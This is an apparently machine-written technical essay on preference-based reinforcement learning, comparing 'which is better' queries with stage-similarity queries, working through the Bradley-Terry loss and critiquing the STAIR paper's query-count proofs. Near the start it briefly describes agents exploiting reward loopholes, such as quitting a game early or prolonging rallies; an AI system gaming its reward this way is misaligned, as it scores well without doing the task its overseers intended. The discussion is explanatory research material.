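# Asking which behaviour is better or whether two behaviours share a stage: human feedback questions in preference-based reinforcement learning

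## The two questions and how a reward is learned from the answers

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses people's judgements of a machine's behaviour to train it. People watch short video clips of the machine at work and answer a question about them. A program infers from the answers how to score each kind of behaviour, and the machine learns to do more of what scores well. Researchers have mostly tried the method on simulated robots and video games, where it is easy to show a person what the machine did but often hard to write a formula for what it should have done.

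A simulated robot arm has to open a window. In one clip, it reaches for the handle. In another, it already has the handle and is sliding the window along. Which clip is better? Do the two clips show the same stage of the task?

Many people would probably say the sliding clip is better, because the window is closer to open. Someone who saw a smooth reach and a clumsy slide might hesitate, or pick the reach. The stage question is easier. Reaching and sliding are different parts of the job, so the answer is no, but that answer doesn't tell us which clip is better. A query is one question put to a labeller, the person who judges the clips, and the usual query in the field is the comparative one, "which is better?". The stage question comes from *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which used window opening as one of its test tasks and divided it into grasping the handle and pulling it.

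### Agent, policy and reward

The agent is the program that controls the arm. At each time step it receives a state, such as the positions of the arm and the window, and chooses an action, such as a movement of the gripper. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every step also yields a reward, which is a single number, and training changes the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones counting a little less.

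Somebody has to write the function that produces those numbers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how agents can find loopholes that let them score well without doing the task, for example by leaving a game early to avoid negative rewards. For some tasks, it isn't clear how to start writing the function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings.

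Preference-based methods replace the handwritten reward function with a learned one, called the reward model. It is usually a neural network that takes one state and one action and returns a number. People watch videos of segments, which are short, fixed-length sequences of states and actions, and answer questions about whole segments rather than scoring individual steps. The reward model has to assign numbers to the individual steps that would explain those answers.

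### The training loop

Luan and colleagues built on a loop that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, set out. It runs as follows.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happened. Before the labeller sees anything, the agent spends a while exploring with no task at all, just visiting as many different states as it can, because clips of an untrained agent moving at random are hard to judge.
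2. The program cuts segments out of the store and chooses pairs of them.
3. The labeller watches each pair and answers the query.
4. The program adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the answers collected so far.
5. It recomputes the reward of every stored step, since the old numbers came from an older reward model.
6. The agent improves its policy on the new rewards, and the loop starts again.

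For window opening, Luan and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries in total, in sessions of 50, with a session every 5,000 time steps.

Asking questions throughout training lets the labeller correct the reward model in the situations the agent now reaches. Christiano and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of collecting all the answers at the start. This led to odd behaviour, because a policy that improves reaches situations that none of the early clips showed. In the video game Pong, an agent trained on early answers alone sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies.

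### One answer, worked through

Step 4 needs a rule that connects a reward model to a person's choice. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Call the reaching clip $A$ and the sliding clip $B$, and write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model gives to step $t$. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers $B$ is

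$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right)}$$

The sum of the rewards within a segment is its partial return. Dividing through shows that the probability depends only on the difference $d$ between the two partial returns and equals $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

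The answer becomes a label $y$, equal to 1 if the labeller chose $B$ and 0 if the labeller chose $A$. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction missed:

$$L = -\left[\, y \log P(B \succ A) + (1-y)\log P(A \succ B) \,\right]$$

Fitting the reward model means changing its parameters to make the average of this loss over all answered pairs as small as possible.

In the main STAIR experiments, a segment has 50 steps, and the reward for each step lies between −1 and 1. As an invented example, suppose the current model predicts an average reward of 0.02 per step for the reaching clip and 0.05 for the sliding clip. The partial returns are then 1.0 and 2.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the slide is about 0.82. The loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, if the labeller chooses the slide, and about 1.70 if the labeller chooses the reach.

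The correction is larger when the predicted probability of the labeller's answer is lower. If the labeller picks the slide, the slope of the loss with respect to each step's reward is −0.18 in the sliding clip and +0.18 in the reaching clip, so training raises the rewards of all fifty sliding steps and lowers those of all fifty reaching steps. If the labeller picks the reach, training does the opposite, and the slope is about four and a half times as steep. If the labeller picks the slide and the average rewards move to 0.06 for the slide and 0.01 for the reach, the difference in partial return becomes 2.5, the predicted probability of the slide being picked becomes 0.92, and the loss on this pair falls to 0.08.

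A single answer raises or lowers the estimated reward of every step in a clip equally, so it can't show which moment in the clip led to the answer. Only many overlapping comparisons can show that. The answers also determine only differences in reward. Adding 0.3 to the reward of every step in both clips changes no prediction, because the clips are equally long.

The formula also assumes that people choose, with some noise, the clip with the higher partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most common model of human preference and tests it against alternatives, such as one in which people judge how far each decision fell short of the best available. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the prediction in the example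 from 0.82 to 0.79. With this change, the model can never give an answer a probability below 5%, which limits the effect of a careless click.

The loss cannot use a stage judgement, because the only answer it takes is a value of $y$, and "These are different stages" does not supply one. The most similar kind of feedback in the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues is the similarity query, which involves three items rather than two. They class it among the kinds of feedback that help a system represent its situation before it learns a reward, separate from those that can teach a reward on their own.

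### How short clips became the standard

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who introduced it independently in 2011. In 2012 Akrour's group asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, while Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons of short stretches, though a program simulated the answers. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained deep neural networks using real people's comparisons of short clips. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. On most of eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human answers per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from about 900 answers given in under an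 hour.

The team asked people to compare clips rather than score them because comparisons were much easier to make consistently. Single frames took nearly as long to judge as short clips and gave the model less information. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so the team looked for the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was going on.

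Wilson's group assumed that one can reset the system to any state, so that both stretches of behaviour can start from the same place. Christiano and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their clips generally start from different states, which they admit makes a human comparison harder to interpret. The different starting states also explain how a clip of reaching can be paired with a clip of sliding.

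Later work mostly kept the question and the formula and changed other parts of the method. PEBBLE changed how the agent learns. *SENIOR* (2025) changed how the program picks pairs and how the agent explores. *UBP2* (2026) still fits a Bradley-Terry model to pairwise comparisons of segments.

### Selection, wording, answer format and presentation

A claim that one kind of question works better than another could be based on any of four changes, so it helps to distinguish them.

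Selection is the choice of which pair the labeller sees. The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation and report that on some tasks it did worse than random choice. PEBBLE's experiments also include a rule that favours pairs whose outcome is hardest for the model to predict. STAIR also favours pairs that a learned measure places close together in the task. In a window-closing example from Luan and colleagues, selection by disagreement alone produced a pair in which one clip showed the window already shut and the other showed the arm still closing it. STAIR's selection produced a pair showing two different ways of closing the window.

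Wording is what the labeller has to decide, including the instructions that come with the question. Christiano's contractors had to "select the one in which better things happen". For the Atari games, they also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, even if one agent had already reached a more advanced level. For the window, a similar instruction would have the labeller disregard how far the window had already moved when each clip began. A change in wording can therefore change the answer for the same pair of clips. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues test the effect of wording by replacing the plain "Which path do you prefer?" and keeping the rest of the procedure fixed.

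The answer format is the set of replies a labeller can give. Christiano and colleagues offered four: left, right, tie and "can't tell". Left or right gives a label of 0 or 1. A tie gives a label of one half, which pulls the two partial returns together and would shrink the gap of 1.5 in the worked example. The team discarded pairs marked "can't tell". *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses pairs of clips, but lets the labeller enter any value from 0 to 1 to express how much better one clip is. In STAIR's human studies, the comparative query had three options, including "indistinguishable", and the stage query had two, same or different.

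Presentation is the order in which a labeller sees the pairs. A labeller who sees fifty pairs from one algorithm and then fifty from another may notice the change and start judging the algorithms instead of the pairs. Luan and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs from the two algorithms they were comparing before asking about stages.

STAIR used stages in training only to select which segments to compare, although its name and its human study both concern stages. Its reward model still learned from answers to "which is better?", and those answers came from a scripted labeller, a program that looks up the task's true reward and prefers the segment with the higher total. Such programs are common in the field because, according to *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), relying on real people makes it impossible to evaluate new algorithms quickly. They also suit the Bradley-Terry model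 unusually well, since they choose by partial return, the quantity that the model assumes people use.

In STAIR, human labellers looked at pairs of clips that the algorithms had already selected and judged whether both clips came from the same stage. Their judgements were used to check whether the learned measure agreed with human ideas of a stage, not to train the reward model. If STAIR's agents learn faster, that is evidence about which pairs to compare, but it doesn't show what a reward model would gain from training on people's stage judgements.

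## What each answer can reveal about the reward

Multiplying every reward in the window task by −1 makes the best behaviour the worst, and a labeller who follows the new rewards gives the opposite answer to every comparative query. In the worked example, the slide goes from 1.5 ahead of the reach to 1.5 behind it, and the probability that the labeller picks the slide falls from 0.82 to 0.18. The answer to the stage question stays the same, because reaching for the handle and sliding the window are still different parts of the task.

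The general version (own derivation) takes one line. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the partial return of a segment $\sigma$. Changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of every partial return, so

$$P_{-r}(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_2))}} = 1 - P_r(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)$$

The stage judgement depends only on which stage each clip belongs to, not on the reward, so no such formula exists for it.

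*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a source of feedback as a function from the true reward to data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. Comparative answers can distinguish a reward from its negative. Stage judgements are the same for every reward function, so by themselves they rule out none. Adding them to comparative answers doesn't narrow the set of possible rewards further unless someone also assumes a link between stages and reward, such as that later stages are worth more. Robot systems that learn from ordered stage labels make an assumption of this kind.

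This takes the stages as given, which is a little too strict. People divide a task into stages with its goal in mind, so their stage judgements may hint at what the task is. But those judgements don't show which behaviour is better. For example, opening and closing a window both consist of reaching for the handle and then sliding the window, but the two tasks reward sliding it in opposite directions.

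### What a stage judgement is still good for

A program can use stage judgements to set aside pairs from different stages, or give them lower priority, before anyone compares them.

A program can use answers about whether two behaviours share a stage to learn which states belong together. Luan and colleagues write the reward as $r(s,a) = r_{\text{stage}}(s) + r_{\text{sa}}(s,a)$, where the first part is the average reward of the stage and the second is how far the reward for a particular action in a particular state is above or below that average. A program that knows which states share a stage can learn the first part once per stage instead of once per state, but it still needs answers about which behaviour is better to learn that value.

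The remaining use of the question about stages is to check a method that selects pairs without asking it. The human labellers in the STAIR study did this check.

Filtering is the use that most directly affects what a reward model learns, because it changes which comparisons the model is trained on, but it also has a drawback.

### One unknown constant for each stage

Comparative answers can, in principle, reveal exactly how much two segments differ in partial return. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and answer the same query many times, the difference is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share who choose the first segment. A share of 88% means that the first segment's partial return is higher by about 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if labellers compare all possible segments of every length an unlimited number of times, the answers determine the reward of every step that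 can occur.

That result relies on comparing stretches of different lengths, including a single step with an empty stretch. In practice, labellers see clips of equal length, so one overall constant stays unknown. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes this constant by convention, requiring all scores to sum to zero. Skalse and colleagues leave the case of restricted lengths to future work.

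One unknown constant is therefore normal. If labellers compare only segments from the same stage, there is one for each stage. The derivation is the author's own. Let $g(s)$ be the stage that state $s$ belongs to, choose any constant $c_k$ for each stage $k$, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c_{g(s)}$$

Take two segments of $H$ steps that both lie wholly in stage $k$. Each partial return rises by $Hc_k$, so the difference between them is

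$$\big(R(\sigma_2) + Hc_k\big) - \big(R(\sigma_1) + Hc_k\big) = R(\sigma_2) - R(\sigma_1)$$

Every predicted probability and the loss stay the same, so more same-stage answers, however many, would not help to choose between $r$ and $r'$.

### A small example with two stages

An invented task has two stages, A and B. At each step the agent takes one of two actions, which are worth 1 and 3 in A, and 6 and 8 in B. A labeller who compares the two actions in A picks the better one with probability 0.88, because the difference is 2. The probability is the same in B because the difference is also 2.

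Now add 4 to everything in A and subtract 6 from everything in B.

| | True reward | Shifted reward | Chance of picking the better action in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A | 1 and 3 | 5 and 7 | 88% under both |
| Stage B | 6 and 8 | 0 and 2 | 88% under both |

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps and starts with a step in A. After each step in A, the agent may stay there or move on to B, and it cannot go back. Under the true reward, the best plan is to take one good step in A and nine in B, for a total of 3 + 72 = 75. Staying in A for all ten steps earns 30. Under the shifted reward, moving to B after one step earns 7 + 18 = 25 and staying in A earns 70. An agent trained on the shifted reward therefore stays in A and gets a true reward of 30 instead of 75, even though the reward model fits every same-stage answer perfectly.

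Some errors of this kind don't matter. The agent still moves on if the shift in A exceeds the shift in B by less than 5, because the best action of B then still looks better than the best action of A. Here the difference is 10, so it does not move on.

The example also assumes that the reward model can set each action's reward independently, as if it stored a separate number for each one in a table. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so it usually can't raise one stage and lower another without changing something else. This may keep the stage values in a sensible relation, but that would be due to how the network generalises, not to the labellers' answers.

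### Why a fixed order makes the constants harmless

If the agent must instead take exactly one step in A and then exactly one in B, there are four possible plans. They are worth 11, 9, 9 and 7 under the true reward, and 9, 7, 7 and 5 under the shifted reward. Every total falls by 2, so the best plan stays the same.

The same holds for any number of stages. If every possible policy spends $n_k$ steps in stage $k$, the shift adds $\sum_k n_k c_k$ to every policy's return, so no ranking changes. With discounting, the stages must also occur at the same times under every policy.

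Luan and colleagues prove their results on the number of queries in a model of this type. Each stage is a single state, and every action leads to the next stage in the chain. The agent therefore only needs to know which action is best within each stage, and it can learn this from same-stage comparisons.

To open a window, a robot arm has to reach the handle before it can pull it, but the time it spends at each stage isn't fixed. The arm can hover beside the handle for the rest of the episode, and it may learn to do this if the learned reward is higher for good hovering than for good pulling.

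*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem when a single constant is added to the reward throughout the task. In one of its grid worlds, the agent loses a point for each step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries. If the −1 is changed to +1, the agent avoids the goal forever, yet no comparison of equally long segments by partial return changes. The paper shows that a constant does no harm when all trajectories from a given state have the same length. With separate constants for separate stages, the time spent in each stage has to be equal, not just the total length. Every episode in the ten-step example has the same length, and the agent still goes wrong.

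Some ways of favouring a stage are safe even when the agent can linger. Skalse and colleagues discuss potential shaping, an older technique that gives each state a potential and adds to each reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Without discounting, a higher potential in B adds a single bonus when the agent enters B and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. A stage constant rewards the agent again at every step it stays, so it can change what the agent does.

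### How the missing information can return

No one compares only segments that lie within one stage. Segments often begin in one stage and end in another, and these carry information about the stage values.

Suppose two clips of $H$ steps start in A and end in B, with $m_1$ steps in A for the first and $m_2$ for the second. The stage constants change the difference between their partial returns by $(m_1 - m_2)(c_A - c_B)$ (own derivation). This change is zero only if the clips cross the boundary at the same moment, in which case the comparison gives no information about the stages.

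Comparing two three-step clips is enough to distinguish the true reward from the shifted one. The first clip has two steps in A and one in B, the second has one in A and two in B, and both show the best action throughout. Their true partial returns are 14 and 19, so the labeller picks the second clip, which crosses earlier, with probability 0.99. Under the shifted reward, the returns are 16 and 11, and the probability of that choice is 0.007. The loss on this one answer is therefore about 5.0 for the shifted reward and 0.007 for the true one.

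A direct comparison between the best action of A and the best action of B also links the two stages, with the same numbers. Connecting $N$ stages takes at least $N-1$ links of either kind, arranged so that no stage is left out. One overall constant then remains undetermined, as it does in any comparison of equally long segments.

STAIR still allows these links. Its selection score is $(c_{\text{stage}} - d_{\text{stage}})(c_{\text{state}} + d_{\text{state}})$, where $d_{\text{stage}}$ measures how far apart the two segments are in the task and $d_{\text{state}}$ measures how much several copies of the reward model disagree about the pair. Both run from 0 to 1. Luan and colleagues tested $c_{\text{stage}} = 2$ and $c_{\text{state}} = 0.1$, among other settings. With those values, the most distant pair scores 1.1 if the models disagree as much as they can, while the closest pair scores 0.2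 if they agree completely, so a cross-stage pair can be selected over a same-stage one. The distance is also computed from the first and last states of the two segments, and in their analysis two segments within one stage rank first, followed by two that cross the same boundary, then two with no stage in common.

I think we can recover the order of the stages from mostly same-stage questions and some that link different stages.

 

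The size of the gap between stages is harder to recover. When the true difference is 5, a labeller picks the action from A only about once in 150 answers, and the program needs those rare answers to distinguish a difference of 5 from one of 8. Comparing the best action of A with the worst of B works better because the difference is only 3, so the labeller picks the action from A about once in 21 answers.

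A scripted labeller that always prefers the higher partial return reveals the order of the returns but not the distances between them. Knox and colleagues show how those distances can matter, using an agent that chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even chances of losing 10 or winning some amount. The gamble is better if the win is worth 11, and the safe action is better if the win is worth 9. A noiseless labeller who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labeller's answers don't reveal which choice is better.

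Similarly, labellers for language models usually compare two responses to the same prompt, which leaves one unknown constant in the reward for each prompt. This does little harm if the model only has to choose a response, since it can't choose its prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) nevertheless argues that there is no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Responses to different prompts differ more in reward on average, and if labellers make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, they judge more of those pairs correctly. In an example with normally distributed rewards, quadrupling the variance raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to 78%.

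This seems to count against same-stage comparisons, but that conclusion depends on the assumption that difficulty comes only from the size of the difference. Luan and colleagues think that comparing efficient movement with precise manipulation is hard in itself. Even a correct answer can reveal little about the reward, as in the comparison with odds of 150 to 1. Sun and colleagues themselves conclude from their error bounds that the two items should be fairly close in reward.

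### If people judge decisions instead of rewards

So far the labeller has judged segments by partial return. Knox and colleagues (2022) propose that people judge them by regret instead, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

The definition needs two quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts perfectly from then on. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and acts perfectly afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum of the shortfalls:

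$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \right]$$

A perfect decision adds 0 and any other adds a positive amount. The partial-return model is the Bradley-Terry formula used so far. The regret model keeps its form but puts regret in place of partial return, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_1)-\text{regret}(\sigma_2))}}$$

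Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips from a task that deducts a point per step. Each clip has two steps, so both have a partial return of −2 and the partial-return model predicts a tie. Both moves are optimal in one clip, for a regret of 0, and both are mistakes in the other, for a regret of 4, so the regret model gives the optimal clip a 98% probability of being preferred. Knox and colleagues also found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did in a grid-world delivery task.

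In the fixed-order version of the two-stage task, the agent takes one step in A and then one in B. The best action in each stage has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 2. The probabilities below are the author's own calculations.

| Action from A | Action from B | Chance of picking B, by partial return | Chance of picking B, by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (best) | 8 (best) | 99% | 50% |
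| 1 (worst) | 6 (worst) | 99% | 50% |
| 1 (worst) | 8 (best) | 99.9% | 88% |
| 3 (best) | 6 (worst) | 95% | 12% |

When both clips come from the same stage, the partial-return and regret models both give an 88% probability that the labeller prefers the better action. Their predictions can be opposite for clips from different stages. A labeller who judges by partial return nearly always prefers the clip from stage B, even when it shows a mistake. A labeller who judges by regret treats two good decisions as equal and prefers a good decision in stage A to a poor one in stage B.

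The case for cross-stage comparisons as a repair is weaker if labellers judge by regret. In the fixed-order task, adding a constant to a stage's reward raises $V^*$ and $Q^*$ by the same amount, so regret doesn't change. The labeller's answers therefore can't reveal the constant, which the agent doesn't need anyway.

In the ten-step task, where the agent may linger, the constants do affect regret, and even same-stage answers can reveal what the agent needs. For example, two one-step clips in A may both show the action worth 3, but in one the agent stays in A afterwards and in the other it moves on. Their partial returns are equal. Staying adds 5 to regret, because it replaces a step worth 8 with one worth 3, so a labeller who judges by regret prefers moving on with probability 0.99. The shifted reward predicts the opposite. This fits a result by Knox and colleagues, who prove that unlimited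 regret-based answers about all pairs of segments identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, and that answers based on partial return do not guarantee this.

The usual training program fits the partial-return formula whichever kind of labeller gave the answers. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that if the answers came from regret, the program learns an approximation of negative regret and uses it as the reward. In the fixed-order task, the ideal result would be −2 and 0 in both stages, so the difference in value between the stages disappears. An agent trained on exact negative regret still behaves optimally, because the best action in every state is worth 0.

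A learned approximation is rarely 0 everywhere, and the error can again determine whether the agent lingers. An undiscounted agent can repeat a loop of behaviour forever if the loop's total is positive, and will try to end the episode if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues compared an agent trained on the learned function as a reward with one that took the highest-valued action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Adding clips of the time after an episode has ended, when every reward is 0, moved the best values closer to 0 but didn't remove the bias.

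## How many comparisons a task with stages requires

When a task's stages come in a fixed order, a program can look for the best action in each stage by asking only about pairs from the same stage or by drawing pairs from the whole task. Luan and colleagues argue that drawing from the whole task requires far more answers. They support this with three propositions, one about whether robot tasks have stages and two about the number of queries.

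### Does a robot task have stages?

Luan and colleagues describe a task as a chain of stages, $\omega_1 \to \omega_2 \to \dots \to \omega_N$. A function $F(s,\omega)$ gives the probability that state $s$ belongs to stage $\omega$. To divide a run into stages, we assign a stage to each time step, starting with $\omega_1$ and either staying in the same stage or moving to the next one at each step. We choose the assignment that gives the highest average of $F$. The multi-stage measure $\mathcal{F}$ is this highest average, taken over many runs of the best policy. It equals 1 if every state clearly belongs to its stage.

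Proposition 1 gives a way to put a floor under $\mathcal{F}$ without knowing the stages. Train a classifier to look at a state and guess the time step it came from. If the classifier is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and its accuracy is $acc$, then

$$\mathcal{F} \ge acc^2$$

Luan and colleagues used the true reward to train expert policies to open a door, a drawer and a window. They recorded a million steps for each task, trained a classifier on a random half of them and tested it on the other half. The classifier guessed the time step correctly 81% of the time, so the floor is $0.81^2$, or about 0.66.

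The inequality is correct, but the proof gets its stages by cutting the episode into equal blocks of time. It takes $F$ to be the classifier's probability that a state comes from a given block. Write $p_k(s)$ for that probability. Assigning every step to the block it really came from gives (own derivation)

$$\mathcal{F} \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k(s)^2\Big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\max_k p_k(s)\big]^2 \ge acc^2$$

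None of this requires a block to have a sub-goal. Suppose a robot rolls along a straight track at constant speed. Its position determines the time step exactly, so the accuracy is 100% and $\mathcal{F}$ is 1, whether we cut the run into two stages or fifty. If an arm instead holds one pose for fifty steps and another pose for the next fifty, the task has two clear stages, but the classifier can't distinguish the steps within a pose. It gets one step right per pose, for an accuracy of 2% and a floor of 0.0004.

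So the 81% accuracy shows that an expert's states change steadily over time. If anything, it suggests that states within a stage differ a lot, since otherwise the classifier could not have picked out single steps. The random split may also have helped the classifier, because steps 40 and 42 of a run could be in the training half while step 41 was in the test half. Accuracy alone also doesn't establish that the classifier was calibrated.

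Opening a window still has stages, because the arm has to reach the handle before pulling it. The stages are given in the other two propositions, so neither depends on this one.

### The stage part of the reward

Proposition 3 relies on splitting the reward into the stage's average, $r_{\text{stage}}$, and an action's difference from that average, $r_{\text{sa}}$. In the earlier two-stage example, $r_{\text{stage}}$ is 2 for A and 7 for B, and the values of $r_{\text{sa}}$ are −1 and +1 in both stages.

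We can split any reward this way once we have chosen the stages, so the split alone assumes nothing about people. Luan and colleagues call the stage part the stage reward bias. When it differs enough between stages, a labeller who judges by reward ranks every action in one stage above every action in another. This happens in the example, where the worst action in B is worth 6 and the best in A is worth 3. Proposition 2 doesn't assume a bias this strong, but Proposition 3 does, and the human labellers in the STAIR study did tend to prefer clips from later in the task.

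### Sorting actions by asking questions

Both propositions use the simplified task from the previous section, a chain in which every action leads to the next stage. The reward model is a table with one entry for each action in each stage. The labeller never makes a mistake, and the program computes everything that follows from the answers.

Learning from comparisons then becomes a sorting problem. There are $n!$ possible orders of $n$ items, and in the worst case each answer to "which is better?" rules out at most half of those that remain. Finding the right order can therefore take at least $\log_2(n!)$ answers.

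Take three stages with four actions each.

| What the program learns | Possible orders | Lower limit on answers | Answers the best sorting method needs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order within each stage | $(4!)^3 = 13{,}824$ | 13.8 | 15 |
| One order of all 12 actions | $12! = 479{,}001{,}600$ | 28.8 | 30 |

Sorting everything takes about twice as many answers. Proposition 2 generalises this to $|\Omega|$ stages with $|\Upsilon|$ actions each, stating that in the worst case, a program that draws pairs from the whole task needs $\mathcal{O}(|\Omega||\Upsilon|\log(|\Omega||\Upsilon|))$ more queries than one that draws only same-stage pairs.

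### Two errors in the proof

The proof reasonably doesn't require the program to learn the whole order. The program can stop once it knows the order within each stage, so many orders of the 12 actions are equally acceptable. The proof puts the number of acceptable orders at $|\Omega|!$, which is 6 here. By this count, the program needs $\log_2(12!/6)$ answers, or about 26.3.

But 6 is the number of ways to stack the three stages as solid blocks, with every action of one stage above every action of the next. The stages can also mix. An action from A might come first, then two from C, then one from B, then another from A. The number of global orders that fit a given order within each stage is

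$$\frac{12!}{(4!)^3} = 34{,}650$$

With this number in place of 6, the program needs $\log_2(12!/34{,}650) \approx 13.8$ answers, the same number as for same-stage comparisons.

A program that can query any pair can query same-stage pairs, so the minimum number of queries it needs is no greater than the minimum for a program limited to same-stage pairs.

The number 6 could be right for a labeller who ranks whole stages as blocks, but then only $6 \times 13{,}824 = 82{,}944$ of the 12! orders were possible to begin with. Dividing 82,944 by 6 gives 13,824, which again corresponds to $\log_2 13{,}824 \approx 13.8$ answers.

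Equation 20 of the paper contains a separate error. The number of ways to order the actions within the stages should be $(4!)^3$, or 13,824, but the equation uses $e^{|\Omega|} \cdot |\Upsilon|!$, which is about 482. Even if we take 6 as the number of acceptable orders, this error raises the difference between the two methods from 12.5 answers to 17.3.

Proposition 2 still holds for a program that learns a single order of all the actions. The lower limit for such a program is higher by $\log_2(34{,}650)$, or about 15 answers. For large tasks, the difference is about $|\Omega||\Upsilon|\log_2|\Omega|$, which grows more slowly with the number of actions than the formula in the proposition suggests. But an agent that goes through the stages in a fixed order doesn't need that global order, and the proof doesn't show that a program drawing from the whole task has to learn it.

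### Only the best action matters

The agent also does not need to sort all the actions within each stage. The proof assumes a worst case in which the best policy becomes clear only after the program has sorted all of them, but in the simplified task the order of the third and fourth actions makes no difference.

Finding the best of four actions takes three comparisons, so three stages take 9, compared with up to 15 for sorting the actions within each stage. No method can do it with fewer than 9, because each action that isn't the best in its stage has to lose at least once to be ruled out, and each comparison has only one loser. With 101 stages of five actions, the minimum is 404 comparisons, while sorting takes up to 707.

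Even when labellers make mistakes, finding the best item takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, show that the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly best item among $n$ grows in proportion to $n$, while a nearly correct ranking takes at least on the order of $n \log n$. Their method is a knockout tournament. It pairs the items at random, repeats each comparison until the winner is fairly certain, and sends the winners on to the next round. Later rounds have fewer pairs, which leaves room to repeat each comparison more often. If the better action wins 88% of the time, as in the two-stage example, their formula gives about 13 repetitions to keep the chance of picking the wrong one below 5%.

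*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) builds its algorithms on methods of this kind, including the knockout tournament. Like STAIR, it favours comparisons between similar options, in this case policies that start from the same state, but it looks only for the best policy and doesn't rank them all.

### What random pairing costs

The sorting limits also assume that the program uses the earlier answers to pick each question. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, treat the items as points in a $d$-dimensional space and assume that people rank them by how close they are to an unknown ideal point. Under these assumptions, a program that uses earlier answers to choose its questions needs on the order of $d \log n$ of them on average, while one that draws questions at random has to ask almost all of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible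 questions.

Something similar holds for a full ranking, without any assumption about a space. No chain of other comparisons can show which of two neighbours in the true order is better, because no item lies between them. The program has to compare them directly, and random draws may take a long time to reach that pair.

Proposition 3 depends on random pairing. With a strong stage reward bias, a cross-stage answer reveals only which stage the labeller ranks higher, and nothing about which action to take within either stage. The useful pairs are the same-stage ones, and their share of all possible pairs is

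$$\frac{|\Upsilon|-1}{|\Omega||\Upsilon|-1}$$

With three stages of four actions each, 3/11 of all pairs of actions, or 27%, are in the same stage. With 101 stages of five actions each, the share is 4/504, or 0.8%. Luan and colleagues approximate this share as $1/|\Omega|$, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of stages, which gives 33% and 1%.

They then multiply the number of queries that a same-stage program needs for sorting by $|\Omega|$, because only about one random query in $|\Omega|$ is useful. Random pairing therefore needs $\mathcal{O}(|\Omega|^2|\Upsilon|\log|\Upsilon|)$ extra queries. If the number of stages doubles, a same-stage program needs twice as many queries and random pairing needs about four times as many.

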